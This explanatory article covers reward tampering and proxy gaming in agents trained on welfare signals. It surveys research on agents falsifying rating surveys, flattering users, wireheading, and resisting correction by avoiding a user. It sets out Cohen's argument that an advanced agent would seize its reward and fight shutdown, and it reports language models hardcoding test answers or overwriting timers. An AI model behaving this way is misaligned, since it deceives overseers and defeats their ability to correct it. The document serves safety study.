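# Reward tampering and proxy gaming by agents trained on welfare signals

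## What a welfare signal is, and what counts as tampering with it

Reward tampering and proxy gaming are two ways an AI system can earn high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted the scores to encourage. Both can happen with any score, including a welfare signal, which is a number developers use in training to track how well a person or the agent itself is doing. For example, a developer might train a chatbot on users' ratings of how they feel, or give a simulated robot internal needs and reward it for relieving them. Training responds only to the number, so if something other than better welfare also raises it, the agent may learn to do that instead.

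### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores called rewards. At each step, the agent is in some situation, called the state, and picks an action using a rule called the policy. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. For a chatbot, the state might be the conversation so far, the action the next reply, and the reward a user's rating.

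Training aims at a high return, which adds up the rewards from step $t$ onwards and counts later ones for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor ($0 \le \gamma < 1$). With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

Many systems add a critic, a second learned function $V(s)$ that estimates the return the policy will collect from state $s$. After each step the critic's prediction error is

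$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) explains this error as how much better or worse a step went than expected. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 for a conversation, which ends after one reply with a user rating of 1.0. Nothing follows, so the next state is worth 0 and the error is 1.0 + 0 − 0.6 = +0.4. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make that reply more likely, and the critic's parameters to raise its prediction. These adjustments are called gradient updates because the gradient gives the direction in which to change each parameter. The error is +0.4 whether the rating is 1.0 because the user feels better or because the rating form has a fault.

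In a board game, a few lines of code can supply the reward. Nobody can write such code to reward good advice, so developers collect human judgments. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models, in which raters choose which candidate replies they prefer and training makes similar replies more likely. Often the training uses a reward model, a learned function that predicts the raters' judgments. A reward model is easy to confuse with a critic, but it scores what the agent has just done, while a critic predicts future scores.

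### People's wellbeing and an agent's own needs

StayWell, a 60-day text-messaging programme for mental health, trained an algorithm on a simple welfare signal, participants' daily ratings of their mood "right now from 1 to 9". According to *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm updated a statistical model for each person every morning. It then chose one of six kinds of supportive message, or none, and a time of day, to get the highest mood rating. The researchers judged the programme by standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety at the start and end. Across 1,121 adults, depression symptoms fell by 25% and anxiety symptoms by 24%. People whose messages the algorithm chose did not improve significantly more than people who got random messages or only the mood question, although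 a later exploratory analysis found a benefit for those with milder depression symptoms. Gaming could occur in this design because the algorithm was trained on mood ratings while the researchers measured success with the questionnaires. But the results are not evidence that it happened, since an algorithm can simply fail to find better messages.

Other signals measure wellbeing less directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions to a chatbot's messages as a stand-in for satisfaction. The recommender system in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) earns a fixed bonus when a user moves from a negative emotional state to a neutral or positive one. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes richer measures, which combine people's reports of how they feel, their reports of what they did,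 and official statistics. These measures are hard to train on. Anderson and colleagues argue that the outcomes that matter arrive late and few systems observe them, so training relies on whatever signal is plentiful and immediate.

Welfare signals of the internal kind come from variables inside the agent. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives an agent in a small grid world three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number $h_k$ between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows a little every step and falls when the matching event happens. The agent's overall drive is the sum of the squared needs, and its reward is the drop in drive:

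$$D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

Metoyer adds this internal reward to an ordinary one for finishing the task, which involves finding a key and unlocking a door. In some runs the agent can also press a button that sets all three needs to zero. The drive at the start of an episode is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so pressing the button right away gives a reward of 0.75 while the door is still locked. "Need" is only a variable name here, and nothing in the setup requires the agent to feel anything.

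### Tampering and gaming

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful taxonomy of reward tampering, using causal diagrams. It defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process, which includes everything that produces the reward: the sensors or people that supply information, the function that scores it, and the data that updates that function.

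Function tampering changes the scoring function. In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the scoring function starts out wrongly favouring rocks. The user corrects it when the agent walks past. Two floor tiles set the points for a rock and for a diamond, and the agent can flip each value between −1 and +1 by stepping on its tile. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both values to +1 and push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. Detouring around the user to avoid the correction also counts as tampering, even though the detour leaves the scoring function unchanged. Function tampering also includes feedback tampering, where the agent corrupts the data used to train the scoring function.

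Input tampering changes the information the reward function receives about the world, but not the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. The scoring program is correct, but its location data is false. Metoyer puts the need-reset button in this class because it changes the need values that the reward function reads, but not the function's formula.

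An agent engaged in proxy gaming raises the score by exploiting an existing error, without altering any of this machinery. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for using bleach because its designer noticed that clean offices use more of it. The robot pours the bleach down the drain. An agent in Metoyer's grid world that keeps dropping a key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieves a need, is also proxy gaming.

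*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) separates two assumptions behind ordinary reinforcement learning. Feedback is accurate if the designer's scoring represents what the designer wants, and secure if it reaches the agent uncorrupted. Gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, and tampering exploits insecure feedback. The paper's simulator stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in a 3D room, so the agent can tamper with the reward by pushing the blocks. The two problems need different remedies. A better scoring rule would stop the robot wasting bleach, but it wouldn't stop an agent from moving the blocks.

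The definitions still leave room for argument. Much depends on what counts as "inappropriate", and Everitt and colleagues accept that tampering exists only relative to conditions the designers assumed would hold, so a description of the environment and the rewards alone cannot settle whether it has occurred. They also note that input tampering is a kind of gaming, in which false information makes the scoring function give the wrong score. Kumar and colleagues can measure how far a stored reward departs from what was written to it, but say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to maintain the mechanism.

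### When the sensor is a person

Cases where the agent influences the person who gives the rating are the hardest to classify. Kumar and colleagues count this as tampering. They describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and encourages dependence on addictive games, because a dependent user is easier to predict and please. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' emotions to get more "likes". If the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, they would call this tampering by systems already in use.

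Tampering is hard to define for a welfare signal because the agent is supposed to change the person who provides the signal. A StayWell message that cheers someone up will rightly raise the rating that StayWell requests three hours later, so influencing the rater cannot in itself be tampering. Kumar and colleagues use the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation as their standard. This works in theory, but nobody can observe those preferences, and good coaching or therapy may change what a person wants.

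A usable way to distinguish proxy gaming from tampering is to ask whether the agent changes a person's answer or the way the person answers. Suppose praise reliably makes people overrate how they are doing. An assistant that flatters users then exploits an existing error in self-report, which is proxy gaming. If it instead persuades them to answer "1.0" whatever their mood, it has altered the measuring instrument, which is closer to tampering. Months of flattery could plausibly both exploit the existing error and change how people answer.

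### "Reward hacking" and "wireheading"

Two older terms, "reward hacking" and "wireheading", cover some of the same behavior, but writers disagree about how much each includes. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any solution that satisfies the formal objective while defeating its purpose, and "wireheading" for the special case where the agent interferes with the physical machinery of its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) equates reward hacking with "specification gaming" and divides it into flawed reward signals and badly constrained environments, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists reward tampering and wireheading as two of six kinds of reward hacking.

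The meaning of "wireheading" is less settled. Everitt and colleagues connect it with tampering with the reward program or its output, a form of function tampering. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, reserve it for manipulating the measurement, and Metoyer uses it for the need-reset button, which is input tampering. Readers therefore have to check which part of the reward process the agent tampered with in each paper.

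Africa and Ting trace wireheading to the rat experiments that Olds and Milner reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The word came later, from science fiction. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the discovery began when James Olds gave a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. Everitt and colleagues recount that when rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a button, they pressed it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep.

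### An invented example: the wellbeing survey

In this hypothetical example, an assistant talks with a person once and then asks them to rate their wellbeing from 0 to 1. The recorded rating is the reward. The assistant can help with the person's problem, flatter them, or alter the survey so that every answer is recorded as 1.0. The figures below are made up, and no real developer could see the column of true values.

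| Action | True wellbeing | Reported wellbeing | Type of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0.6 | 0.6 | intended task |
| Flattery | 0.4 | 0.8 | proxy gaming |
| Altering the survey | 0.4 | 1.0 | input tampering |

Helping scores highest on true wellbeing but lowest on reported wellbeing, where altering the survey scores highest. Locking the survey is not enough to make helping the best-scoring action, because flattery still scores 0.2 higher. Correcting for flattery but leaving the survey open is not enough either, because altering the survey then scores 0.4 higher than helping.

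Suppose the assistant starts out choosing each action a third of the time. The critic learns to predict the average report, 0.8, so its error is −0.2 after helping, 0 after flattery and +0.2 after altering the survey. The first updates make helping rarer and survey-altering more common. As the average report rises, so does the critic's forecast, and flattery soon scores below the forecast too. By the end, true wellbeing has slipped from about 0.47 to 0.4, but a developer who watches only the reports has seen the average rise steadily from 0.8 to nearly 1.0.

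The label in the table depends on how the developer uses the survey answers. Falsifying the recorded answers is input tampering if a fixed program converts them into reward. If the developer also trains a reward model on the answers, the same falsification becomes feedback tampering.

That calculation assumed an assistant that already tries all three actions, and researchers disagree about what happens if it doesn't. Much depends on whether trained agents act in order to get reward. An agent that does might alter the survey the first time it noticed the chance. If training only strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, an assistant that has always helped has no particular reason to look for the survey. Researchers also disagree about how an agent would learn to tamper. It might find the survey by trial and error, carry over a habit from milder gaming, or receive gradients that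 pass directly through the scoring function.

Another proposal is to keep the agent's identity, reward and critic in separate components, but this may not remove the incentive to tamper. Africa and Ting, who study language models that grade their own work, conclude that cutting the link between grade and reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate the grade. They warn that a model sufficiently aware of its situation might still inflate its grades, for instance to influence whether developers deploy it. In the invented example, separation could put the survey out of the assistant's reach. Flattery would still work, because it raises the reward by influencing the user, and the assistant has to talk to the user in any design.

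## The incentive view: tampering pays unless the objective is designed otherwise

In the invented wellbeing survey, altering the form scored 0.4 higher than helping. On the incentive view, that gap is the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning defines success as receiving a high total reward, so tampering is the better strategy whenever it raises that total more than honest work would. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because they can find more ways to reach the reward process. Everitt and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable agent could get around most attempts to isolate or encrypt that process, so they look instead for objectives under which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

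### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) gave the problem an early formal treatment in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's inputs and runs any program the agent gives it. At first it passes every observation through unchanged. Each idealised agent considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights them by prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run such an agent, but the idealisation rules out a lack of intelligence as an explanation for any misbehaviour.

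A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau work out when it is sure to do so. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

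$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work earns no reward, the threshold is 0.5. If it earns 0.6, as helping did in the survey example, the threshold is about 0.71. A higher reward for honest work raises the threshold, but an agent whose confidence in the box passes the threshold will still use it unless honest work already earns the maximum.

Ring and Orseau also consider three agents that don't maximise reward. One has a goal defined by what it observes, and it programs the box to produce the right observations. Another gets utility from predicting its inputs correctly, and it programs the box to produce predictable ones. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, avoids constant use of the box, because inputs it programmed itself would teach it little about the outside world. The weakness therefore extends beyond reward to other goals that the agent can satisfy by controlling its own inputs.

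The paper then lets the environment overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best strategy as an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact. Because the box fixes its reward at 1, the agent can lose reward only by losing its program. The agent can fake its reward and leave its other observations unchanged, so it can still perceive the rest of its environment accurately. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" and "arguments" and give proofs only where they can.

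### Reading incentives from a diagram

Ring and Orseau needed a separate argument for each agent. Everitt and colleagues use a more general method, the causal influence diagram, which shows what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

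In a simple diagram of a texting program like StayWell, the choice of message affects the person's mood, the mood affects the rating, and the rating affects the reward. If the program could also change the rating form, the diagram would have a second route from its decision to the rating, through the form.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. Influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. The weather may affect people's moods, but no path runs from the agent's decision to the weather, so the agent has no incentive to influence it. If every path from X to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, its only possible reason to influence X is to make X more informative about something else. An assistant might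 ask a clarifying question for this reason.

These diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* affect another, and the actual effect may be zero. For example, an agent gains nothing by changing a scoring function that already gives every state the maximum reward, even if the diagram shows a path for doing so. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. Showing that tampering actually benefits the agent requires comparing its returns with and without tampering. Proofs of absence also depend on the diagram being correct, since each missing arrow is an assumption about the world and the designer may have forgotten a route.

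### Rocks and diamonds

The rocks-and-diamonds grid allows this comparison. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

The two $\theta$ values are the points that the floor tiles set. Both start with the wrong sign: −1 for a diamond and +1 for a rock. The grid in the paper has one diamond and two rocks. If all three fit in the goal area, the agent's main options give these rewards per step once everything is in place:

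| Course of action | Value of a diamond | Value of a rock | Objects in goal | Reward received | Reward intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user, leave the tiles alone | +1 | −1 | diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, leave the tiles alone | −1 | +1 | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond tile | +1 | +1 | all three | 3 | −1 |

Honest play earns the least per step and is the only option that does what the designers want. But tampering takes longer, so which option earns more overall also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest play gets the diamond into place by step 10, and full tampering takes until step 30. Ignoring rewards along the way, the two totals are equal at step 40. By step 100, honest play has earned 90 and tampering 210. If the agent instead discounts future rewards over an endless episode, tampering earns more only when the discount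 factor is above about 0.947.

In the diagram for this grid, the agent's action affects the reward by two paths, one through the positions of the objects and one through the tile values. The remedies that Everitt and colleagues describe are meant to remove the second path and keep the first.

### Scoring the future with today's function

One remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. At time $k$, the agent predicts the future states that each plan would lead to. It then scores all of them with the function it has now, $\theta_k$, instead of the function that will be in place when they arrive:

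$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_k)$$

Flipping a tile no longer raises a plan's score. If diamonds count −1 today, a plan that fills the goal with diamonds scores badly, whatever the tile is set to tomorrow.

But the function may still change, and the agent will then start working towards something else. It might push rocks into the goal area, have its function changed when it meets the user, and then push the rocks out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and describe two kinds of agent that handle it differently.

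A TI-considering agent takes future changes into account. In the grid, it predicts that meeting the user would make it gather diamonds later, and its current function scores a diamond at −1. If it avoids the user, it can keep gathering rocks for a reward of 2 per step. So it leaves the tiles alone, walks around the user and collects rocks. The agent resists correction even though it has no incentive to seek a more generous scoring function. Everitt and colleagues connect this with Stephen Omohundro's argument that agents will tend to protect their goals from change.

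A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions. It expects a reward of 2 per step whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to take a detour to avoid them. The direct route runs past the user, who corrects the function, and the agent then plans with the corrected function and gathers diamonds. The agent also has no reason to seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep pushing rocks.

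Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between these designs depends on the main danger. A TI-considering agent protects its scoring function from accidents, while a TI-ignoring agent leaves the user free to change it. Earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, are TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action, may be TI-ignoring.

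The guarantees also need assumptions about the scoring function. Both designs require it to be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Both designs also require the function to score states of the world and not its own future settings. The TI-considering design also assumes that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

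Other remedies let the agent plan for corrections without resisting them, by having it learn the intended reward function through a process its actions cannot bias.

### Scoring beliefs or histories instead of observations

None of this stops input tampering, which leaves the reward function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of the grid. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

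One remedy is to score the agent's full history of actions and observations. A history that includes four visits to the fake-diamond tile differs from one in which the agent pushed a real diamond, even if the last observation is the same. Everitt and colleagues show that some history-based function always avoids the problem, provided a fixed policy reliably does the task. Their proof uses a function that rewards only that policy. In the grid, it rewards the agent for going up one square, then right, then stopping. They admit that such a function has little practical use, since anyone who could write it could program the behaviour directly. It also would not prevent function tampering, because once the agent replaces the function, the original can no longer penalise the agent.

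Scoring the agent's beliefs is more practical. Many agents keep an internal estimate of the world's state and use it to predict what they will see next. Bill Hibbard proposed computing reward from this estimate. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can predict that the picture will stay in view and still estimate that the real square behind it is empty. In the grid, adding a fifth fake diamond clears the view, so an agent trained to predict its observations has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are.

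For this to work, the agent's beliefs must represent progress on the task, which requires its observations to reveal that progress at least sometimes. The scoring function must also read those beliefs correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model encodes 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched the agent from one code to the other, the same scoring function would start rewarding the opposite behaviour. Here too, a TI-considering agent may try to protect its predictive model from change, while a TI-ignoring one has no such incentive, as long as the scoring function is fixed and the model is private.

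The first condition is hard to meet for a welfare signal, because an assistant's beliefs about a person's wellbeing come largely from what the person says and does. If everything the assistant observes is the same for a happy user and for one who claims to be happy only out of politeness, it will form the same beliefs about both.

Critics also object that belief-based scoring requires an accurate model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This reply is fair for gross errors but weaker for an agent that understands most of the world well and is wrong mainly about how people feel.

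### Treating reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that instead treats reward as evidence about an unknown "true" utility function, which scores states of the world, and tries to score well on that function. Their running example is a chess agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A clever enough ordinary agent would alter its sensors to always report 1. Their agent is supposed to use its rewards to learn which positions count as wins.

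This change is not enough by itself. An agent that treats every reward as accurate will receive a 1 from its altered sensor and conclude that the altered state is worth 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary one does.

Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent makes two forecasts for each state $s$. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive reward $r$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ deserves reward $r$, averaged over all the utility functions it considers possible. The agent may take an action only if the two forecasts match in every state that could follow. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the true function gives some state a 1, and a 50% chance that it gives a 0. With an honest sensor, both forecasts put the chance of a 1 at 50%. With an altered sensor, the agent is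 certain to receive a 1, but the chance that the state deserves it is still 50%. The forecasts disagree, so the action is forbidden, and nobody has had to list which actions count as tampering. Under this restriction, the value of an action becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true function. The received reward has dropped out. The agent can still learn from it, however. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside should not change your mind about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

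The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that the two forecasts match whenever the sensor is honest, and that at least one action is allowed. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose the starting probabilities $C(u)$ so that the forecasts match. They also assume that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts them, so the proof does not cover proxy gaming. If flattery makes people overrate their wellbeing, the agent will treat the inflated ratings as honest evidence that flattery is good for them.

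The restriction also doesn't deal with an agent that changes what people value. Marcus Hutter had raised the possibility that an AI rewarded by humans might manipulate or threaten them, and *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) addresses this problem. Hibbard's agent uses its model of the world to simulate how people would value a course of events. If it always uses people's latest values, it keeps up as those values develop, but it also has an incentive to make people easier to please. Using values from one fixed date removes that incentive. But the design also moves the date forward as time passes, and the agent might rewrite itself to keep the date from changing.

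Hibbard chooses people's latest values and adds a penalty. The agent compares how people would have rated a series of events before it acted with how they rate the same events afterwards. An action that makes people rate those events more highly scores zero. This would discourage an assistant from teaching its users to settle for less. It would also give zero to a therapist who helped someone take more pleasure in ordinary life, so it does not distinguish good influence from bad. The agent has to generalise correctly from past penalties to new actions, so Hibbard doubts that anyone could prove the method works and suggests estimating its reliability statistically.

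### Two hypotheses about where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make the most ambitious argument for the incentive view. They consider an idealised agent that learns its goal from its observations, and conclude that it can never "disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a high reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

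Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The box gives a perfect welfare signal, with no errors for an agent to exploit, but two hypotheses explain all the agent's past rewards equally well. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records.

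The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Because of how the equipment works, the reward will follow the paper, which shows that the distal hypothesis is false. After that, an agent that maximises reward will try to control what the camera sees.

The test is worth running only if enough steps remain to make up for the reward it gives up. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis only a 10% chance. Honest work earns 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1.0 if the hypothesis is true, and the test takes one step that earns nothing. The test gives up 0.6 and gains an expected 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 on each later step, so it raises expected total reward if more than 15 steps remain. If thousands of steps remain, even a small probability is enough to justify the test.

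The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It will plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeing the value of information.
3. It will not start with such a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis that it ignores the proximal one.
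4. Testing the two hypotheses will cost it little.
5. If it has a rich enough set of possible actions, some course of action will probably let it take control of its reward.
6. It will probably beat less capable opponents, including humans, in any contest that it can win.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment, and the last two lead to catastrophe. Once the agent controls the camera, its reward can fall only if something interferes, such as people switching it off. Cohen argues that it would use all available resources, including those people need to grow food, to make interference ever less likely, even building defences against comets. Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

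### Objections to the assumptions

The assumption about bias depends most on the setting. Cohen accepts that it would probably fail for an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory that includes planet Earth and a computer simulating the game, so a rational agent would not bother to test the complicated theory. But Cohen argues that an agent doing useful work in the real world needs to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. An assistant trained on wellbeing surveys seems closer to the second case, since it has to model people and may well know how software collects ratings.

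An interviewer suggested showing the agent tampered readings in training and marking them as invalid. Cohen answered that the mark would be one more physical signal. The agent could revise the proximal hypothesis to "what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which fits the data just as well. Cohen conceded that enough such exceptions might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for an agent to consider, and said the idea deserved study.

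The assumption that tests sacrifice little reward fails for a myopic (short-sighted) agent. In the calculation above, an agent that cared about only the next five rewards would never run the test. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently myopic agent should be safe from this problem, but warns that the safe horizon may be hard to judge. An agent that maximises reward over the next hour might find a way to stop the clock that ends the hour. Cohen also proposes a setup that targets the fifth assumption, in which the agent and its human operator stay in a sealed room and the agent cares only about rewards it receives before the operator leaves. The agent might still manipulate the operator, but it would gain nothing from effects outside the room. However, people outside would benefit only from what the operator learns and can explain.

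Cohen has also designed an agent for which the assumption of rational planning fails. In the interview, Cohen said that progress in reinforcement learning was unlikely to produce such an agent without a special effort. The argument is therefore a prediction about the technology's default path, which deliberate design could change.

Cohen argues that it would not be enough for an agent to edit the memory cell that stores its reward, because people would notice and shut the agent down, and it would lose all its future reward. The agent would also have to secure the computer. Cohen thinks that setting other AI systems to guard the agent would not work either. If the guards also maximise reward, the agent can offer to secure maximum reward for them too, and they have no reason to refuse.

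Some critics reject the picture of an agent that looks for the source of its reward, because they think trained agents need not want reward at all. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any human at getting reward without trying to. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend the early rounds working out what raises the score and the later rounds doing it. Cohen considers this the same as trying to maximise reward. The example supports the claim that some tasks require an agent to learn its goal as it goes, but it doesn't show that the agent would look for reward outside the game. Cohen still needs the assumption about bias to reach that conclusion.

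The argument also has few implications for weaker systems. When an interviewer asked whether milder versions of the problem might appear earlier, Cohen doubted it, reasoning that an agent that cannot take over would be switched off for doing anything that looked bad, so tampering would be a poor way to earn reward in the long run. A well-behaved agent today is therefore weak evidence against the argument. If an agent tampers today in a setting where nobody would switch it off, that shows that tampering can earn reward, but not that the catastrophe would follow.

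### What an optimiser would do and what training produces

Everitt and colleagues propose remedies that stop agents from earning reward by tampering, but they acknowledge that someone still has to write a good scoring function. They also assume that the agent learns while in use, in the same environment that produces its reward, and leave systems trained in advance on stored data for later work.

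A more basic limit is that the causal diagrams and proofs don't show that training on a reward produces an optimiser of that reward. They show which actions would serve a given objective, and hence what a capable optimiser of that objective would have reason to do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes outer alignment, which concerns the objective used in training, from inner alignment, which concerns what the trained model itself pursues. Everitt and colleagues use this distinction and describe their focus as "solely on outer alignment". *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise calls the analysis of incentives with causal diagrams descriptive, and adds that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.

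## The reinforcement view: training instils habits, not a wish for reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that training on reward doesn't usually produce an agent that wants reward. Reward changes an agent's parameters after the agent has acted, so it strengthens whatever produced the action. If an agent never tampered with its reward during training, then training didn't reinforce tampering.

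### Reward as reinforcement

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations. While it works, its network is computing things like where the rubbish is and how to reach the bin, so training mostly strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, training would make it press more, but Turner sees no reason for it to start, because no past update has strengthened decisions made in order to get the button pressed.

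Turner thinks part of the confusion comes from the word "reward", which suggests something pleasant that any agent must want. Turner proposes "cognition-updater" instead, and reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that pursue it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who spend their lives maximising the number of their descendants. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

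Some reinforcement-learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that the proofs require the agent to keep trying every action, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. If an agent never tries tampering, its training data never includes the high reward that tampering would bring.

In the invented wellbeing survey, an assistant that never alters the form can still learn to flatter, because it does try flattery, and flattery scores higher than helping. Turner's argument therefore gives some reason to expect that an agent won't tamper with its reward, but no reason to expect that it will avoid proxy gaming it discovers in ordinary use.

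The argument also does not cover an agent that tampers by accident. If the robot bumps the button early on, training will make it more likely to do so again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. By then, a robot that cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

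Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with an explicit model of the world. Turner accepts that an idealised agent built to maximise reward, like the one Ring and Orseau studied, would take control of its reward.

### What Turner has since revised

Language models now often exploit flaws in their training tasks, for example by writing the expected answers to a test into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner's follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues that this doesn't refute the 2022 essay. A model that writes in the answers has found an unintended way to pass the test, but it need not care about the reward signal.

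That distinction is less clear than Turner suggests. A reader of the follow-up recalled a model that was told to make a function run quickly and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another commenter classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. Overwriting it is input tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definitions, even if the model was only trying to get a low time.

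Turner has given up one of the original arguments, that a wish for reward would have to take hold early in training, when the agent doesn't yet know that reward exists. This may be true of a robot that learns from scratch, but a language model has read about reward and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. If some of its early reasoning concerns reward, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

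### A critic that can dislike the plan

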